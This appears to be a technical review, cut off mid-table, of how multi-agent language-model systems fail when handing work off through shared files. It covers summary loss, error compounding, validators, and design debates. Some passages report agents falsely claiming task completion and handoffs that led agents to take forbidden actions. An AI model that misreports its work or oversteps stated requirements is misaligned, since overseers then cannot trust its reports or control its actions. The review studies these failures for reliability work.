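# Failure Modes of Multi-Agent Language-Model Systems That Hand Off Work Through Shared Files

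## How agents hand work to one another through files

In a multi-agent language-model system, several language models each do part of a task and pass on their results. These systems write programs, search scientific literature, run simulations and prove theorems. In many of them, one model saves its results, such as a table or a draft, to a file and gives the next model only the file's location. This saves a good deal of space and money, but it also lets mistakes spread, because a model can cite, forward or build on a file whose contents it never received.

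### Agents, contexts and workspaces

A language model reads and produces text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The text it has available when it produces its next output is its context, and the context cannot exceed a fixed length called the context window. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) gives a window of 1,000,000 tokens for Claude Fable 5, a model from Anthropic. The model's output depends only on its context and what training has built into it.

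An agent is a language model that works in a loop. The model requests an action, such as running a program, searching the web or opening a file. Ordinary software, called the harness, performs the action and adds the result to the model's context. The loop repeats until the model gives an answer without requesting another action. The actions an agent can request are its tools. The harness also stores the files and controls what enters the context. The workspace is the directory or code repository where agents read and write files.

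When a task is too large or too varied for one context, an orchestrator, which can be an agent or a plain program, divides it into parts. It assigns the parts to subagents, each with its own context, and combines their results. Anthropic's research system works this way. Willison (2025), a programmer, had doubted that using several models was worth the trouble when one good prompt would usually do, but was persuaded by Anthropic's description of the system. A handoff is the transfer of a result from the agent that produced it to the agent that uses it. An intermediate result is one that a later stage takes as input.

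### One task in two designs

Suppose a user wants a short report on a city's warmest month last year. The orchestrator has three subagents: one downloads a year of hourly temperature readings, one analyses them, and one writes the report. The weather service's server drops the connection for a while, and the July readings never arrive.

Under inline delivery, the contents go into the receiving model's context. The download agent returns the readings as text, the orchestrator copies them into its instructions for the analysis agent, and the findings reach the writer the same way. Under the other design, the agents exchange file references, which are paths or other pointers to the contents. The download agent saves `data/readings.csv` and returns that path. The analysis agent writes a small program that loads the file and calculates monthly averages, then saves the averages to a second file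 and returns its path.

The table follows both versions. An agent has "seen" something here if the text stood in its context at some point.

| Step | Inline: seen | Inline: accepted unchecked | File references: seen | File references: accepted unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Download agent finishes | The readings that arrived | That the server sent all of them | The download tool's message, perhaps a few lines of the file | That the file is complete |
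| Orchestrator passes the readings on | The readings as the download agent returned them | That they match the server's copy | A path and a sentence of description | That the file exists, and everything about its contents |
| Analysis agent works | The readings as the orchestrator copied them | That two rounds of copying changed nothing | Whatever its own program prints | That this is the right file, complete and in the expected units |
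| Writer works | The findings, and any readings the orchestrator included | The calculation | The averages, if it opens the file | The calculation and the data behind it |
| Orchestrator answers the user | Readings, findings and report | The calculation | Three paths and three claims of success | Nearly everything |

Under inline delivery, the gap in the July data is in three agents' contexts, though they may all miss it among thousands of rows. Under file references, there may be no readings in any model's context. The analysis agent's program opens the file, and the model receives only what the program prints. A list of monthly averages would have only eleven entries, which is a fair hint that July is missing, but a single line naming August as the warmest month would give no hint.

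Designs between the two are common. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes passing the full history, passing a summary and passing only relevant excerpts. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (2026) presents a system in which agents post short summaries to a common log with files attached by reference, and other agents open a file only when the summary isn't enough.

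### Why designers prefer references

*KVMem* (2026) notes that file reads, logs, edits and discussion in a realistic workspace can use up 200,000 tokens of context. Models also reason less well as their input grows, which Tirmazi and colleagues call context rot, so the useful context limit is often well below the official one.

Some intermediate results are too large for a model's context window. Labate, Azevedo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Context Window Overflow in AI Agents*, gave one agent two chemistry tools. One tool computes a grid of about two million numbers that describes a molecule, and the other searches for molecules with similar grids. The run failed with an error when the grid was delivered inline, but finished in about 1,234 tokens when a pointer replaced it. The inline version would have needed an estimated 20.8 million tokens. On a smaller job that both methods could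 handle, extracting ingredients from a safety data sheet, pointers cut average token use from 6,411 to 842 and the time from 43 seconds to 11. These tests used a single agent moving data between its tools, but the savings should carry over to teams, where the same data would otherwise pass through several contexts.

Passing data through messages also costs money and time. Tirmazi and colleagues give Fable 5's prices as $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, and its speed as about 65 written tokens a second. A year of hourly readings is roughly 100,000 tokens. If the download agent reads them and writes them out for the orchestrator, which then reads them and writes them out again for the analysis agent, the handoff costs $12 and takes most of an hour before analysis begins. A harness can copy the text without a model retyping it, which removes most of the cost and delay,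 but each model still has to read the data. Passing a file path instead takes only a few dozen tokens.

The last reason to hand off work through files is that they keep results intact. A model that passes on a result in its own words may alter it, and the next model may alter it again. UT Austin's *Sequential subagents*, a set of course slides, lists links to sources, qualifiers and open questions as the first things a summary loses. Tirmazi and colleagues measured a severe case. They had Anthropic's summarising service condense a context containing 15,000 items, after telling it that the only later questions would be whether a given item was on the list. The answers afterwards were close to random guesses, whereas a file would have kept all 15,000 items.

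Before the current systems, Hong, Zhuge and colleagues (2023) raised the worry about retelling in *MetaGPT*, comparing conversation between agents to the game of telephone. They built a simulated software company in which a product manager, an architect, a project manager, engineers and a tester passed one another requirement documents and design diagrams. The documents went into a shared pool, and an agent started only when everything it depended on had arrived. MetaGPT still delivered the text of the documents to the agents that needed them, so it is more a precursor to handing off work by file reference than an example of it. In the first versions, agents that reviewed code overlooked errors, so Hong and colleagues added a step that ran the code and returned the test results to the engineer.

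### The MechMath Agent Team

*MechMath Agent Team* (Cao, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for mathematical research in which the orchestrator forwards files without looking inside them. One subagent, the sketcher, receives a file with the problem statement, breaks the problem into lemmas (smaller statements used to prove the main one) and submits a report file. The orchestrator then starts the next subagent, such as a verifier, and forwards the one file it needs. The orchestrator tracks the work with a ledger that lists each task's identifier, description, owner and status. Subagents cannot write to the ledger, so they cannot mark their own work as finished.

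File-system permissions let each subagent write only in its own directory. A later agent can't overwrite an earlier one's work, and files from failed attempts stay in place. Other subagents receive a file only after it passes validation and the orchestrator approves it. The orchestrator hasn't read the file, so it has little besides the validation result on which to base its approval.

Much therefore depends on the validators, which are components separate from the producer that accept or reject intermediate results. A rule-based validator applies fixed checks in code, so the same input always gets the same result. The MechMath Agent Team uses format checkers, which reject malformed drafts before any model examines their logic, and Lean, a programming language whose compiler checks formal proofs. A model validator is a language model that judges the work. The system uses model validators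 to look for gaps in proofs written in ordinary prose and to compare formal statements with their originals.

One of its results is that every nonnegative integer is the sum of a triangular, a pentagonal and a heptagonal number. The proof used 137 subagents, and the formal version runs to more than 3,500 lines of Lean. On the first review of that version, a model validator found that it covered the computer calculations with an overly broad axiom, an assumption that Lean accepts without proof. The system replaced this with two explicit, narrower assumptions, one a classical theorem and the other the result of a computer-certified case check. Lean could not have detected the problem because it allows axioms to be declared.

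Over two months the system solved 11 problems, some with mathematicians taking part. Mathematics suits this design because a compiler can settle whether an intermediate result is right. Hardly any other field has such a check, and no compiler can verify a file of temperature readings, for example. Cao and colleagues report no comparison with the same system under inline delivery, so it is hard to tell how much the file handoffs contributed.

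### Where a handoff can fail

The file may be missing or may not be at the path given. This is the easiest failure to notice, since a program that tries to open a nonexistent file stops with an error. It is harder to notice if the receiving agent works around the error, for example by picking another file with a similar name. The producing agent may also have reported a file that it never wrote. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compared agents' claims of completion with the recorded state of the systems they were operating. Rates of false success ranged from 13% to 89% depending on the model. These were single agents on tasks such as retail customer service. The rate was 3% in settings where an independent process could verify the agent's actions, and 44% to 52% in settings without one. Such a process can check the workspace against a workflow contract, which is a written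 list of the stages, files and dependencies that a task needs.

The file may be outdated. If the download agent fetches July an hour later and overwrites `readings.csv`, the averages already on disk are still based on the old version. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) uses the term "stale dependency" for a file that has changed since the agent read it.

A file's contents can also be wrong. For example, the data for July may be missing, or a column labeled Celsius may hold Fahrenheit values. The path works, the format is valid, and every program runs to the end. A silent failure is a wrong or missing result that raises no error and is passed on as a success. It usually takes the form of a correctly formatted file with wrong contents.

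An agent may pass on a file without opening it. In the chemistry experiment, the first tool reported where it had stored the grid, and the model passed that address straight to the second tool. No number from the grid enters the model's context in the published trace. This is the right way to move data, and it produces the savings. It becomes a failure when the agent makes claims about the contents, such as that the data look complete, based only on the file name.

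An agent that opens the file may still misread it. *Workspace-Bench 1.0* (2026) tested agents on office-style workspaces with many interdependent files. The agents were fairly good at exploring the workspace, but for most of them, understanding files in mixed formats and tracing which file came from which were among their weakest skills. One configuration scored nearly 50% on exploring the workspace and about 30% on understanding mixed formats.

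The last possibility is that the file arrives intact, current and correct, but without the reasons behind it. For example, the download agent may have left out two weeks in March because the station's sensor was faulty. If that explanation is only in the download agent's context, the analysis agent finds an unexplained gap and may fill it in. Some designers knowingly accept this risk to keep contexts short. In *MarkovSim* (2026), which runs engineering simulations, each agent hands over a folder in a fixed format without its reasoning, and the agent that executes the simulation plan does not receive the original problem specification again. That can work if the format has a place for everything that matters. *What Should Agents Say?* (2026) found that passing only the finished product was efficient in a pipeline of larger models but did less well with a smaller model, possibly because the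 weaker sender left out information that the receiver needed.

A handoff can also mention a requirement without making clear that it is binding. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied cases in which an earlier agent had correctly found that something had to happen before work could continue, and varied the handoff given to the agent that did the work. Handoffs often reduced the requirement to a caveat, which the next agent could mention and then ignore. Restoring the full description raised recognition of the obstacle from 6.2% to 99.2% and cut the rate of forbidden actions from 85.2% to zero. The UT Austin slides suggest a partial remedy, which is to include with every file a short machine-readable receipt that lists the file's status, the evidence, the commands run and the questions still open.

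*Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Rehman, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) classifies 944 problem reports from 21 projects. In the largest category, the most common problems involved coordination and handoffs (62 reports). Among problems of memory and shared state, the most common were lost context (42) and inconsistent state (36). In one project, the agents kept working on the placeholder address example.com instead of the site the user had specified. The counts cover all handoffs, not only those through files, and they probably understate silent failures, because someone has to notice a problem before reporting it.

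### How errors compound

Error compounding is the fall in the chance of a correct final result as a chain of fallible stages gets longer. Let each of n stages be correct with probability p, independently of the others, and let any single error spoil the result. The chain then succeeds with probability

p × p × … × p = p^n

If each stage succeeds independently with probability p = 0.95, all ten stages succeed with probability 0.95^10, or about 0.60, so the chain fails about 40% of the time.

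Now put a validator after each stage. It catches a share d of the errors, and a stage that it rejects gets one retry, which is again correct with probability p. A stage can end up correct in two ways: it was right at once, or it was wrong, the validator caught it and the retry was right. The probability is

p + (1 − p)dp

With d = 0.8 this is 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.988, and ten such stages succeed with probability 0.89.

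Validators reject good work as well. If a share f of correct results meets a false alarm and goes through the same retry, there are three ways to end up correct: right and accepted, right but rejected and then right again, or wrong, caught and then right. The sum is

p(1 − f) + pfp + (1 − p)dp

With f = 0.1, the per-stage figure is 0.855 + 0.09025 + 0.038 = 0.98325, and the ten-stage figure drops to 0.84. The expression simplifies to p + p(1 − p)(d − f), so under these assumptions a validator helps exactly when it is more likely to reject a wrong result than a correct one. Even then, about seven in ten rejections in this example hit correct work, because correct results are so much more common than wrong ones.

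Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, gives a more general version in which a needless correction can do more harm than a fresh attempt would. If half of the false alarms in the example led to a damaged result, the ten stages would succeed with probability 0.54, which is worse than with no validator. Dastidar also measured a real validator on spreadsheet tasks, in a system that the company Leni built and tested itself. The validator caught about 20% of errors, 75% of the attempted repairs worked, and no false alarm did observable damage. With those values, the success probability for ten stages at 0.95 each would rise only from 0.60 to about 0.65. The catch rate was measured on whole tasks and may not apply to single stages, but the 0.8 assumed in the example looks generous.

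The assumption that nobody checks the retry matters least, because a second check and a second retry would only raise the 0.89 to 0.90. The assumption that any one error spoils the result matters a lot. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models, working as single agents, on chains of requests to online services. They succeeded on 74% of chains of 20 subtasks, 33 percentage points above the product of the success rates for the separate subtasks. Part of the gap arises because the benchmark checks only the final answer, the final state and a deliberately small number of earlier steps on which something later depends, so a chain of 20 has fewer than 20 places where an error is fatal. In 77% of the failed runs, the agent had brought the system into the correct state and went wrong only in delivering the answer.

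*Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that reliability falls faster than independent errors would predict, and attributes this to positive correlation between errors across steps. But positive correlation alone should make reliability fall more slowly. If ten stages each succeeded 95% of the time and always succeeded or failed together, the whole run would succeed 95% of the time, compared with about 60% if their errors were independent. A steeper fall suggests that stages get worse as the run goes on, perhaps because the context fills up. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats p^n, the success rate of n independent stages that each succeed with probability p, as a baseline that real runs can exceed or fall short of, which seems the right way to use it.

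Retries are often less likely to succeed than first attempts. A failed attempt that stays in the context can contaminate the next one, so *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) gives retries a separate probability of success. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites figures showing that edits by SWE-agent, a coding agent, with the old model GPT-4 eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. If retries in the example without false alarms succeeded at that lower rate, the ten-stage figure would be 0.76 instead of 0.89. The MechMath Agent Team can avoid this problem by giving a failed subtask to a new copy of the subagent, whose context does not contain the failure.

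The formulas also treat d as one number for all errors. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) models it as varying from case to case, with some errors that the producer tends to make and the validator tends to accept. More checks by the same model, or by models with the same blind spots, leave those errors in place, so reliability approaches a ceiling below 1. In a small example from Dastidar's system, the validator, a separately trained small model, rescued 6 of 400 spreadsheet tasks, compared with 2 when the model that had made the spreadsheets did the checking.

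## Anthropic's research system: what is lost between a subagent and its orchestrator

Claude's Research feature answers a question by having several agents search the web and the user's documents at the same time. Anthropic described the system in June 2025 in *How we built our multi-agent research system*. In the post, Anthropic warns of the same "game of telephone" between agents that worried Hong and colleagues when they built MetaGPT, and recommends that subagents save their work and return a reference to it.

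### How the system works

The orchestrator, which Anthropic calls the lead agent, first makes a plan. It saves the plan to a memory outside its context, because the harness truncates a context that passes 200,000 tokens and the plan could be lost. The lead agent then starts three to five subagents in parallel, each with its own part of the question. Each subagent searches, checks what it still needs, and searches again until it has enough to report. The lead agent combines the reports into an answer, and a separate agent adds the citations.

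In the passages that Willison quotes, Anthropic describes search as a form of compression, in which subagents explore different sides of a question and condense the most important parts for the lead agent. Some loss is therefore intended. But the subagent selects what to leave out, and the lead agent, which has the context to judge what the whole answer needs, never receives the omitted material.

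On Anthropic's internal research evaluation, a team with Claude Opus 4 as lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents scored 90.2% higher than a single Opus 4 agent. That is a relative gain, so if the single agent had scored 40, the team would have scored about 76. One question asked for every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. *How Anthropic Built Multi-Agent Deep Research* puts the number of companies at 65. The team found the answers by dividing up the list, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed to find them.

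In Anthropic's data, a single agent typically uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system uses about 15 times as many, or nearly four times as many as the single agent. On a browsing test, token use explained 80% of the variance in performance, a figure that ZenML's *Building Production Multi-Agent Research Systems with Claude* also reports. The 90.2% figure is therefore hard to interpret, because the multi-agent system had more tokens as well as more contexts, and a single agent with the same token budget might have closed much of the gap.

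### What two rounds of summary drop

In Anthropic's system, a finding is retold at least twice, once when the subagent reports to the lead agent and again when the lead agent writes the answer. In an invented example, a user asks whether a heat pump would lower the heating bill.

| Stage | Text | What has gone |
|---|---|---|
| Subagent's notes | One trial, 41 homes, one mild winter. Heat pumps cut bills by 38% compared with electric radiators, but by only 12% in poorly insulated homes. Link to the trial. No trial found for homes heated by gas. | Nothing yet |
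| Subagent's report | A field trial found that heat pumps cut bills by 38% compared with electric radiators, and by less in poorly insulated homes. | The link, the size of the trial, the mild winter, the 12% figure and the open question about gas |
| Lead agent's answer | Research shows that heat pumps cut heating bills by 38%. | The comparison with electric radiators, the exception for poor insulation, and the fact that there was only one trial |

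A user with a gas boiler and draughty windows would get a number that doesn't apply to their house, even though the subagent's report fairly summarizes its notes and the answer doesn't badly distort the report.

Anthropic's human testers noticed that early agents consistently chose content farms, which are sites built to rank highly in search results, over better sources such as academic PDFs. A lead agent that receives a claim without its link can't tell which kind of source the claim came from. The agent that attaches citations may then find a source that fits the sentence but isn't where the claim originated.

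Under Anthropic's remedy, the subagent stores its notes outside the conversation and gives the lead agent a lightweight reference to them. The notes keep the 12% figure, the link and the question about gas, and any later agent can read them in the original wording. That agent has to open the file first, a step the next section discusses. Anthropic offers the remedy as practical advice and does not report how much it helps.

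The message that comes with the reference can still mislead. Sun and colleagues, who studied how binding requirements turn into caveats, also tested changes other than summarising. Some handoffs repeated that the risk was low, put a deadline ahead of the obstacle, or left an unresolved approval for the next agent. Others cited an earlier exception as if it still applied. A file containing the original requirement doesn't help much if the covering message has already persuaded the reader that the matter is minor.

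### What the file leaves out

Suppose the subagent had also found a second trial, with savings of 15%, but set it aside because the heat pumps were an older type. Suppose too that it had assumed electricity prices would stay the same and suspected, without checking, that the households in the first trial were unusually careful with energy. None of this would be in the notes, because the subagent recorded only its findings.

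The lead agent can read the whole file and still proceed as if there were only one trial. If it sends another subagent to look for more evidence, that subagent may report the 15% trial as a new discovery. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists this kind of failure, in which the sender omits something important and the receiver fills the gap incorrectly instead of asking. It recommends structured handoffs, in which the output follows a predefined schema and software can check that every part is there.

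A schema could require headings for rejected options, assumptions and doubts. That would probably have kept the 15% trial in the record, since the subagent knew it had rejected that trial. The assumption about electricity prices is harder to capture, because an agent can make an assumption without noticing. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) studied the handoff of rules that an agent had worked out for itself, rather than facts it had received. All six models in the study, from two providers, showed a loss at the handoff. A longer file or a better template can't recover what the first agent never put into words.

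### Cognition's case for sharing everything

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, published a post called *Don't Build Multi-Agents* the day before Anthropic published its post. *Context Engineering* (2025), a blog post about the argument, sets out Cognition's two principles. The first is that agents should share their full traces, not just individual messages. A trace is the record of everything an agent has done, including the files it examined, the questions it asked and the answers it got. The second is that actions carry implicit decisions, and conflicting decisions lead to bad results.

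Walden Yan, a co-founder of Cognition, explained the reasoning in a session that Jason Liu wrote up as *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025). His example is a copy of Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird flies between green pipes. One subagent builds the background and another builds the bird. The background might look like a Mario game, and the bird might look like it came from a different game. Each subagent has only the main agent's instructions to work from, and each result could reasonably be said to follow them.

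File references wouldn't help here, because the conflict lies in choices that neither subagent mentioned. The parts wouldn't fit together even if both files arrived intact. The same can happen with data. In the weather example from the previous section, the download agent might save the times in UTC while the analysis agent treats them as local time. A few hours of readings would then end up in the wrong month, and the column heading "time" wouldn't reveal the error.

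Sharing the main agent's full trace solves only part of the problem, because subagents working in parallel still can't see one another's decisions. Cognition therefore preferred to have the work done in sequence, with every step visible to the next. On long tasks the accumulated record overflows the context window, so Cognition trained a model to pick out the important parts of earlier conversations. This reintroduces a summary, and although a specialised model may lose less than an ordinary one, it can still leave out something a later step will need.

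Anthropic's post describes a different way of dealing with the same difficulty as Cognition's, though it wasn't a reply. The lead agent gives each subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. *How We Built Our Multi-Agent Research System* (2025) reports that short instructions had worked badly. In one case, a vague request to research the semiconductor shortage led subagents to duplicate one another's work. With detailed instructions, the lead agent makes more of the decisions itself, before the subagents can make conflicting ones.

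The choice of task matters at least as much. The board members of one company don't depend on those of another, so 65 searches can run separately with little risk of conflict. Chase (2025), in *How and when to build multi-agent systems*, argued that the two posts had a lot in common despite their titles, and that systems that mainly read are easier to build than systems that mainly write. Two agents can read the same page without interfering with each other, but two agents writing parts of the same program have to agree on many details. The distinction seems right to me as a rule of thumb, although research involves decisions too. If one subagent counts directors who have announced their departure and another doesn't, the combined list will be inconsistent.

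### What the two companies have said since

Anthropic is more cautious in a later post, *Building multi-agent systems*. The company has seen teams spend months on elaborate multi-agent designs and then find that better prompts for a single agent worked just as well. In its tests, multi-agent systems used 3 to 10 times as many tokens as single agents on equivalent tasks. In one experiment with a planner, an implementer, a tester and a reviewer, the subagents used more tokens on coordination than on the work itself.

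Anthropic says this happened because those teams divided the work by type. The agent that writes the tests doesn't know why the implementer made certain choices, and the reviewer hasn't seen what the implementer tried. Anthropic advises dividing work by the context it needs, so that the agent that builds a feature also tests it. Separate agents suit independent lines of research, components with a clearly defined interface, and checks that need little background. A later section on model validators covers these checks.

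The post's own example shows why a subagent needs to know in advance what the receiver will need. A customer-support agent has to diagnose a faulty product, and a subagent looks up the order. The order history takes up more than 2,000 tokens, and the subagent returns only the order's status and purchase date, in 50 to 100 tokens. This keeps the support agent's context short. But if the fault came from a replacement part sent last month, the support agent would not know that the record mentioned one.

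Cognition has moved in the other direction. In March 2026, its *Devin can now Manage Devins* announced that one Devin could divide a large task among several others, each in its own virtual machine. A month later, Cognition wrote that a narrow class of multi-agent systems now works, in which extra agents contribute intelligence while "writes stay single-threaded", meaning that one agent makes all the changes. The managed Devins fit this description only loosely, since they work in parallel and the coordinating Devin has to resolve any conflicts.

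One of Cognition's designs withholds context. According to ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production*, the agent that reviews Devin's code starts without Devin's history and looks only at the changes. It finds an average of two bugs in each proposed set of changes, about 58% of them severe. Cognition says this works because a short context makes the reviewer sharper, and because a reviewer that hasn't read the instructions is freer to question them. Devin, which has the fuller context, then decides which reported bugs to act on.

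When a weaker model asks a stronger one for advice, on the other hand, Cognition found that giving the stronger model a copy of the weaker model's full context worked well. So sharing everything seems justified when the receiver must continue or advise on the same work, but less so when it must look at the result afresh. ZenML lists three problems that Cognition still regards as open: how a weaker model can learn when to ask a stronger one, how a subagent can pass on a discovery that should change what the others are doing, and how to transfer context without giving the receiver too much.

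### Where the information goes missing

Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough*, divide the loss between a sender with a broad context and a receiver with a narrow one into three parts. Externalization loss is useful content that the sender doesn't put into the message. Absorption loss is content in the message that the receiver doesn't take in. Action-closure loss occurs when the receiver takes in the content but doesn't turn it into the right action. In their model the parts add up:

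L_total = L_ext + L_abs + L_close

In the heat-pump example, leaving out the question about gas is an externalization loss. If the report mentions poor insulation and the lead agent overlooks it, that is an absorption loss. If the lead agent registers the point and still promises 38% to someone with a draughty house, the loss is in action closure.

Xie and colleagues tested single steps from six benchmarks. At each step the receiver had to choose the right target, such as a file, and the right type of action, such as an edit. In the main experiments, the receiver was a small Qwen model (Qwen3.5-9B), and a larger Qwen model sent it messages of at most 128 tokens. The table shows the share of steps the receiver got right on four of the benchmarks.

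| Benchmark | No message | Short message | Sender's full context |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextBench (finding relevant code) | 63.3% | 77.5% | 29.4% |
| ToolSandbox (tools that keep a state) | 88.9% | 65.3% | 90.3% |
| τ-bench (customer service) | 13.9% | 13.9% | 16.7% |
| BFCL (calling functions) | 98.0% | 75.0% | 100% |

The short message helped on ContextBench, where the receiver lacked information, and hurt on ToolSandbox and BFCL, where the receiver did almost perfectly without it. On ContextBench, sending the full context was much worse than sending no message, but that result depends on the small receiver. With GPT-5.4 as both sender and receiver, accuracy on ContextBench was 60.0% with no message, 77.7% with the full context and 85.3% with the short message.

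The message lengths show signs of externalization loss. On ContextBench, 404 of 480 messages hit the 128-token limit. Those messages raised accuracy by about 11 percentage points, while the 76 that fit within the limit raised it by about 33 points. Some of the difference may be because steps that need a long message are harder to begin with.

To isolate what happens after a message arrives, Xie and colleagues gave eight receiving models the same messages, written by DeepSeek-V3.1. Seven picked the right target between 70% and 74% of the time. When they had picked the right target, six of the eight nearly always chose the right action too. But GLM-5, which was the best at finding the target, chose the right action in only 54.5% of such cases, and MiniMax-M2.5 in 5.3%. In a similar test, the wrong answers included choosing to read a file when the benchmark expected an edit. Whether that should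 count as a failure is debatable, because a handoff by file reference requires the agent to read the file before changing it.

Accuracy also depends on the form of a message. When Xie and colleagues recoded messages without changing the target, accuracy fell by 13.5 points on τ-bench and 6 points on ContextBench, but did not fall on BFCL. They also prove that on some tasks a receiver would make no errors with the raw context but errs almost half the time with a message that contains everything relevant to the decision.

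None of these conditions involved a file path, so any implications for file references are inferred. A reference can reduce externalization loss, but only for content that the subagent wrote down, because a file can hold far more than 128 tokens and no intermediate agent rewrites it. It doesn't fix absorption loss and may add to it, since the receiver has to open the file and find the relevant part. It has no direct effect on action closure. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate* (2026) makes the related point that delivering fewer tokens can leave the receiver with more reasoning to do, and a bare path is close to the fewest tokens a handoff can have.

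A designer who wants to know what a summary costs can't simply compare success rates, because the summary also shortens the context, and that helps. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) separates the two effects. It takes the negative logarithm of the success rate, so that effects which multiply become effects that add, and defines the handoff tax as

h = G_M − G_H + the cost of the longer context

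where G_M is the negative log success rate when the agent starts from the summary, and G_H the same quantity when it starts from the full workspace. Suppose an agent succeeds 85% of the time from the full workspace and 80% from the summary, and separate measurements show that the longer context alone multiplies the success rate by 0.9. With a short context and nothing missing, the agent should succeed 0.85 / 0.9, or about 94%, of the time. The missing material brings this down to 80%, which gives a tax of about 0.17. The raw difference of five points hides most of the loss.

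### When agents receive the information and still go wrong

Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied agents that debate a question over several rounds. They ran 7,300 tasks, including medical and financial questions, ethical judgments and programming problems, and 3,543 ended with a wrong answer. From the 3,211 failures that went beyond one round, they built a taxonomy with six broad categories: reasoning, communication, consensus, recovery, coordination, and the use of tools and evidence. A language model did most of the labelling. Three people who had not seen the taxonomy described what had gone wrong in a sample of 200 failures, and 93.4% of the errors they named fitted one of its detailed labels.

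A debate could have several labels. Failures of recovery, in which the agents didn't correct an error, appeared in 94.9% of the failed debates, and failures of consensus, such as agreeing too early, appeared in 83.4%. A high rate of recovery failures is expected, because a debate that ends with a wrong answer has, almost by definition, failed to correct something.

The comparison with 500 successful debates is more informative. Of these, 91.2% also contained at least one error, and reasoning errors were equally frequent in both groups, at 35%. The largest difference was in persistent wrong framing, where the agents keep misunderstanding the question in the same way. This occurred in 8% of successful debates and 60% of failed ones. The majority overruled a correct minority answer in 13.5% of debates, while a correct minority answer changed the result in 5.8%.

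Pitre and colleagues note that their debates don't fully represent agents that work mainly through files, and most of the models were fairly small. Still, the debating agents could read one another's answers directly, and that often wasn't enough. A lead agent that has misunderstood the user's question could likewise read every file its subagents saved and interpret the contents to fit that misunderstanding.

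Access to evidence made a larger difference than any other design choice. On two sets of questions that require combining facts from several documents, letting the agents retrieve documents cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. Increasing the team from three agents to seven brought no significant improvement. File references can provide similar access by letting the agent that writes the answer go back to the evidence instead of relying on another agent's account.

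## The PHREEQC experiment: agents that answer from the wrong file

Saving a result in a file preserves it, but an agent must still open the file to use it. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (Zhang, Chundur and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that could answer from either a simulator's official report or a shorter file they had asked the simulator to write. Both files usually contained the right answer. Three GPT models often answered from the shorter file without opening the report, which led them to wrong answers. The experiment used a single agent with a tool, so applying its results to handoffs between agents is an inference.

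### One result in two files

PHREEQC is a program that simulates water chemistry, such as how acid changes a solution. The same input always gives the same output. Each run writes a report called `result.out`, which is divided into sections and can reach 846,800 characters. The user can also have PHREEQC write selected quantities to a short second file, which gives the values with more digits.

A domain expert wrote the original set of 200 questions. Each describes a simulation and asks for one quantity, such as the pH after a reaction step, with four options. The wrong options usually differ from the right one only in the last digit, so an estimate isn't enough. Zhang and colleagues re-ran every question and dropped 42, including 17 whose answer depended on the simulator's numerical settings and 9 whose setup lacked units. Of the remaining 158, 137 had numeric answers. No model scored above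 46.2% without the simulator. An experienced PHREEQC user who had not written the questions got 60 of 75 right, chose a wrong option on 2, and declined to answer 13 because the simulation matched none of the options.

Each agent could read, write and list files and run PHREEQC. It had 24 steps to reach an answer. The harness delivered the report in one of six ways.

| Delivery | What the agent received after a simulation |
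|---|---|
| Inline | The report, with the middle cut out if it exceeded 100,000 characters |
| Table of contents | A list of the report's sections and their line numbers, from which the agent could read the lines it wanted |
| Keyword search | File names and sizes, plus a tool for searching the report |
| Hybrid | The report if it fitted within 100,000 characters, otherwise the table of contents |
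| Table of contents with file instruction | The table of contents and an instruction to answer from the report |
| Table of contents with rounding instruction | The table of contents and an instruction to round correctly |

Zhang and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. All six models now have successors.

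Question 121 asks for the pH of pure water after a first dose of sulfuric acid. The options are 2.750, 2.751, 2.748 and 2.745. GPT-5.1, working with the table of contents, wrote an input file that requested a second output file, `sel.out`, containing the pH. After the run, the harness listed both files and the 19 entries of the table of contents. One entry pointed to the section of the report that gives the pH as 2.751.

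The agent opened `sel.out` instead of that section. The pH there was 2.75065, which rounds to 2.751 at three decimals, but the agent cut off the last two digits and chose 2.750. When the report was inline, the same model chose 2.751.

Zhang and colleagues call this evidence substitution, meaning that the agent answers from output it defined itself without opening the tool's official report. The file containing that output was correct, and reading it was reasonable. The agent's answer was wrong because the answer options had the same precision as the report and the agent mishandled the extra digits in its own file.

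### What the agents computed, saw and answered

An agent can answer incorrectly because it simulated the wrong thing, never received the correct value, or received it and still chose another option. Because PHREEQC is deterministic, Zhang and colleagues could tell these cases apart without a human or model judge. They rebuilt every input file from 5,773 runs and repeated all 11,007 simulator calls. They then searched the new outputs, and everything the agent had received, for the correct value.

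This gives three rates for the numeric questions. Let p be the share of runs in which the agent's simulation produced the correct value, s the share of those in which the value reached the agent's context, and c the share of those in which the agent answered with it. Some agents also get the answer right without having seen the value, for instance by picking the option nearest to a wrong result. If u is the share of such runs, then

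accuracy = p × s × c + u

Zhang and colleagues call the three stages build, exposure and closure. Exposure resembles the externalization loss that Xie and colleagues measured between agents, and closure combines their other two losses.

| Model | Delivery | Computed the value (p) | Saw it, if computed (s) | Answered with it, if seen (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Inline | 52.6% | 98.6% | 94.4% |
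| GPT-5.1 | Table of contents | 54.5% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
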